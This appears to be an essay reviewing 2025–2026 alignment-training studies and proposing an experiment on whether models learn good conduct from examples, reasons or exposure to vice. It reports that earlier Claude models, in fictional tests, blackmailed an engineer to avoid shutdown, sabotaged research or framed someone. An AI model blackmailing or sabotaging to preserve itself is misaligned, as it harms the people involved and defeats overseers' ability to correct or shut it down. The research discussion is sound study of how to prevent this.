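In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found stronger effects when examples of good conduct came with reasons. They tried to correct a fault in earlier Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests, which gave it chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

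Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples presented the same sort of temptation, so the difference came from the responses.

Next, the researchers created conversations in which the user, rather than the AI system, faces an ethical dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests almost to zero. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than before training. The dilemmas were the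 same in both cases, so nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

The advice also improved behaviour more generally. Kutasov and colleagues used separate automated audits to look for many kinds of misconduct. Training on situations like those in the original tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in the audits. Of the models compared, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct in an audit.

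This is good evidence that a model needs more than exposure to temptation, but weaker evidence that the temptation is unnecessary, because good advice about a dilemma has to discuss what is wrong. To persuade a manager not to hide a failed safety test, an adviser has to say what hiding it would involve and whom it could hurt. The better answers may have contained more vice than the worse ones. In the first set of examples, the assistant sometimes ignored the chance to misbehave, but after training on the advice, the model considered threatening to expose the engineer's affair, described what this would involve, and rejected it as manipulative, which is similar to what Milton wanted a virtuous person to do.

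Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories describe the character's thoughts as well as its actions, and many involve nothing worse than a difficult conversation with a user. In a shorter version of the audit, the constitution documents and good examples improved every score, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

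The stories are the best evidence here that examples of good conduct can help without showing the vice. A story about a character who stays calm with an angry customer teaches nothing about blackmail. But Claude had already learned about blackmail from ordinary pretraining data, so the stories may have taught it what to do with that knowledge. They might help less with a model that had never been trained on anything about threats or secrets. A story about resisting a serious wrong would not settle the question either, since it has to include the wrong.

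Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why their stories worked. The rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining* had little effect, perhaps because they contained less about their characters' reasons, or because the models were less capable.

Reasons can also affect what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents discussing different sets of principles, then gave them identical examples of good conduct. The models could learn different values from those examples. Mara's kindness might likewise teach one boy to welcome newcomers and another to please the teacher, depending on how someone explained it.

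### How easily bad examples undo good ones

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a task in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They trained it on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for dispatchers, then on 8,192 examples in which the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

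The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the dispatcher put profit first. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Like Mill's nominal Christians, it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A large amount of good text therefore gives little protection if even a few later examples show the assistant behaving differently.

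Descriptions of good conduct also worked less well than examples. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in the later training. The documents about the charter raised one model's compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced examples of dispatchers following the rules with general descriptions. This fits Aristotle's view that people become good by practising from childhood. But choosing a profitable ship is hardly a vice, and a model might give up an invented shipping rule more easily than a rule against cruelty.

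### Raising a model

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, would make good conduct part of almost everything a model learns. They propose rewriting the pretraining data as the experience of a single character, who reads *Moby Dick*, talks to a kind grandfather about forestry, and reflects on both. The character would begin with simple definitions of honesty, go on to historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and finish with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. This order is like Plato's, except that a guide is present from the start.

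They support this with an argument rather than an experiment. They think values a model learns together with its knowledge will be harder to remove than values its developers add afterwards, and they compare this to bringing up a child. The comparison is only suggestive, because the model predicts a conversation with a grandfather rather than taking part in one.

Existing models would also have to rewrite the data, although Aydin and colleagues regard those models' values as superficial. The researchers reply that such models behave well when nobody is trying to manipulate them. This addresses the risk that a model would sabotage the data, but not the risk that it would judge poorly. If the model rewriting the data is too forgiving of flattery, it could pass this fault on through every book the new model learns from.

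Even if the proposal worked, it wouldn't separate the two explanations, because the character learns about both corruption and honesty. In one sample text, the character reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data and sees how one lie required more lies.

Three of these researchers later helped test a related method. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the training documents. Each comment applied a written constitution to the text before it. A classifier had rated half of the documents with comments as harmful and half as harmless.

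A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them only at the end. This conflicts with the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that late examples can work nearly as well, though the two experiments used different texts and tests.

Minder and colleagues also trained smaller models, in a comparison that comes closer to separating the effect of good responses from that of exposure to vice. Models applied the constitution less well when only harmless documents or only harmful documents carried comments than when both kinds did. This suggests that a model benefits from good responses to vice as well as to ordinary life. But each restriction probably also reduced the number of comments, and the harmful documents stayed in the training data even without comments.

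When the researchers used loss masking on the harmful documents but not on the comments, the model did little better on the constitution test than a model without comments. This is some evidence against the view that good responses alone explain the benefit, since the model was still trained on those responses.

However, the classifier was bad at identifying harm. Another model checked 975 documents that the classifier had given the worst possible rating and found 61% of them harmless. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about commenting on a wide range of web pages than about commenting on vice.

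### The missing experiment

None of these experiments kept the good responses the same while adding or removing the bad text they answered, and no published study seems to have done so. A researcher could do it with four models, pretrained from scratch on the same filtered data plus one of these additions:

| Addition | Text that comes first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vice and good conduct | Classmates mock a new pupil | Mara sits with him |
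| Good conduct only | Classmates discuss the timetable | Mara sits with him |
| Vice only | Classmates mock a new pupil | Mara opens her book |
| Neither | Classmates discuss the timetable | Mara opens her book |

The additions would be equally long, and all four models would receive the same post-training. If only the examples of good conduct improve behavior, the first two models should behave about equally well, and better than the others. If only acquaintance with vice improves it, the first and third should do best. If each depends on the other, only the first should improve much. The researcher could add a fifth model, whose stories show Mara joining in the mockery, to test whether the subject matters more than the example.

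The researcher should test recognition and conduct separately. A model that learned only from Mara's kindness might behave as well as the first model but fail to notice when a user describes being mocked, and an average of the two scores would hide this failure.

The experiment could separate an example of kindness from the cruelty it responds to, but not an explanation of cruelty from the cruelty it explains. Mara can sit with the new pupil whether or not anyone has mocked him, but she can't explain why the mockery was cruel if there wasn't any. To test explanations, a researcher would have to vary how much of the vice to show the model, for example by quoting the insult in one version and only mentioning it in another.
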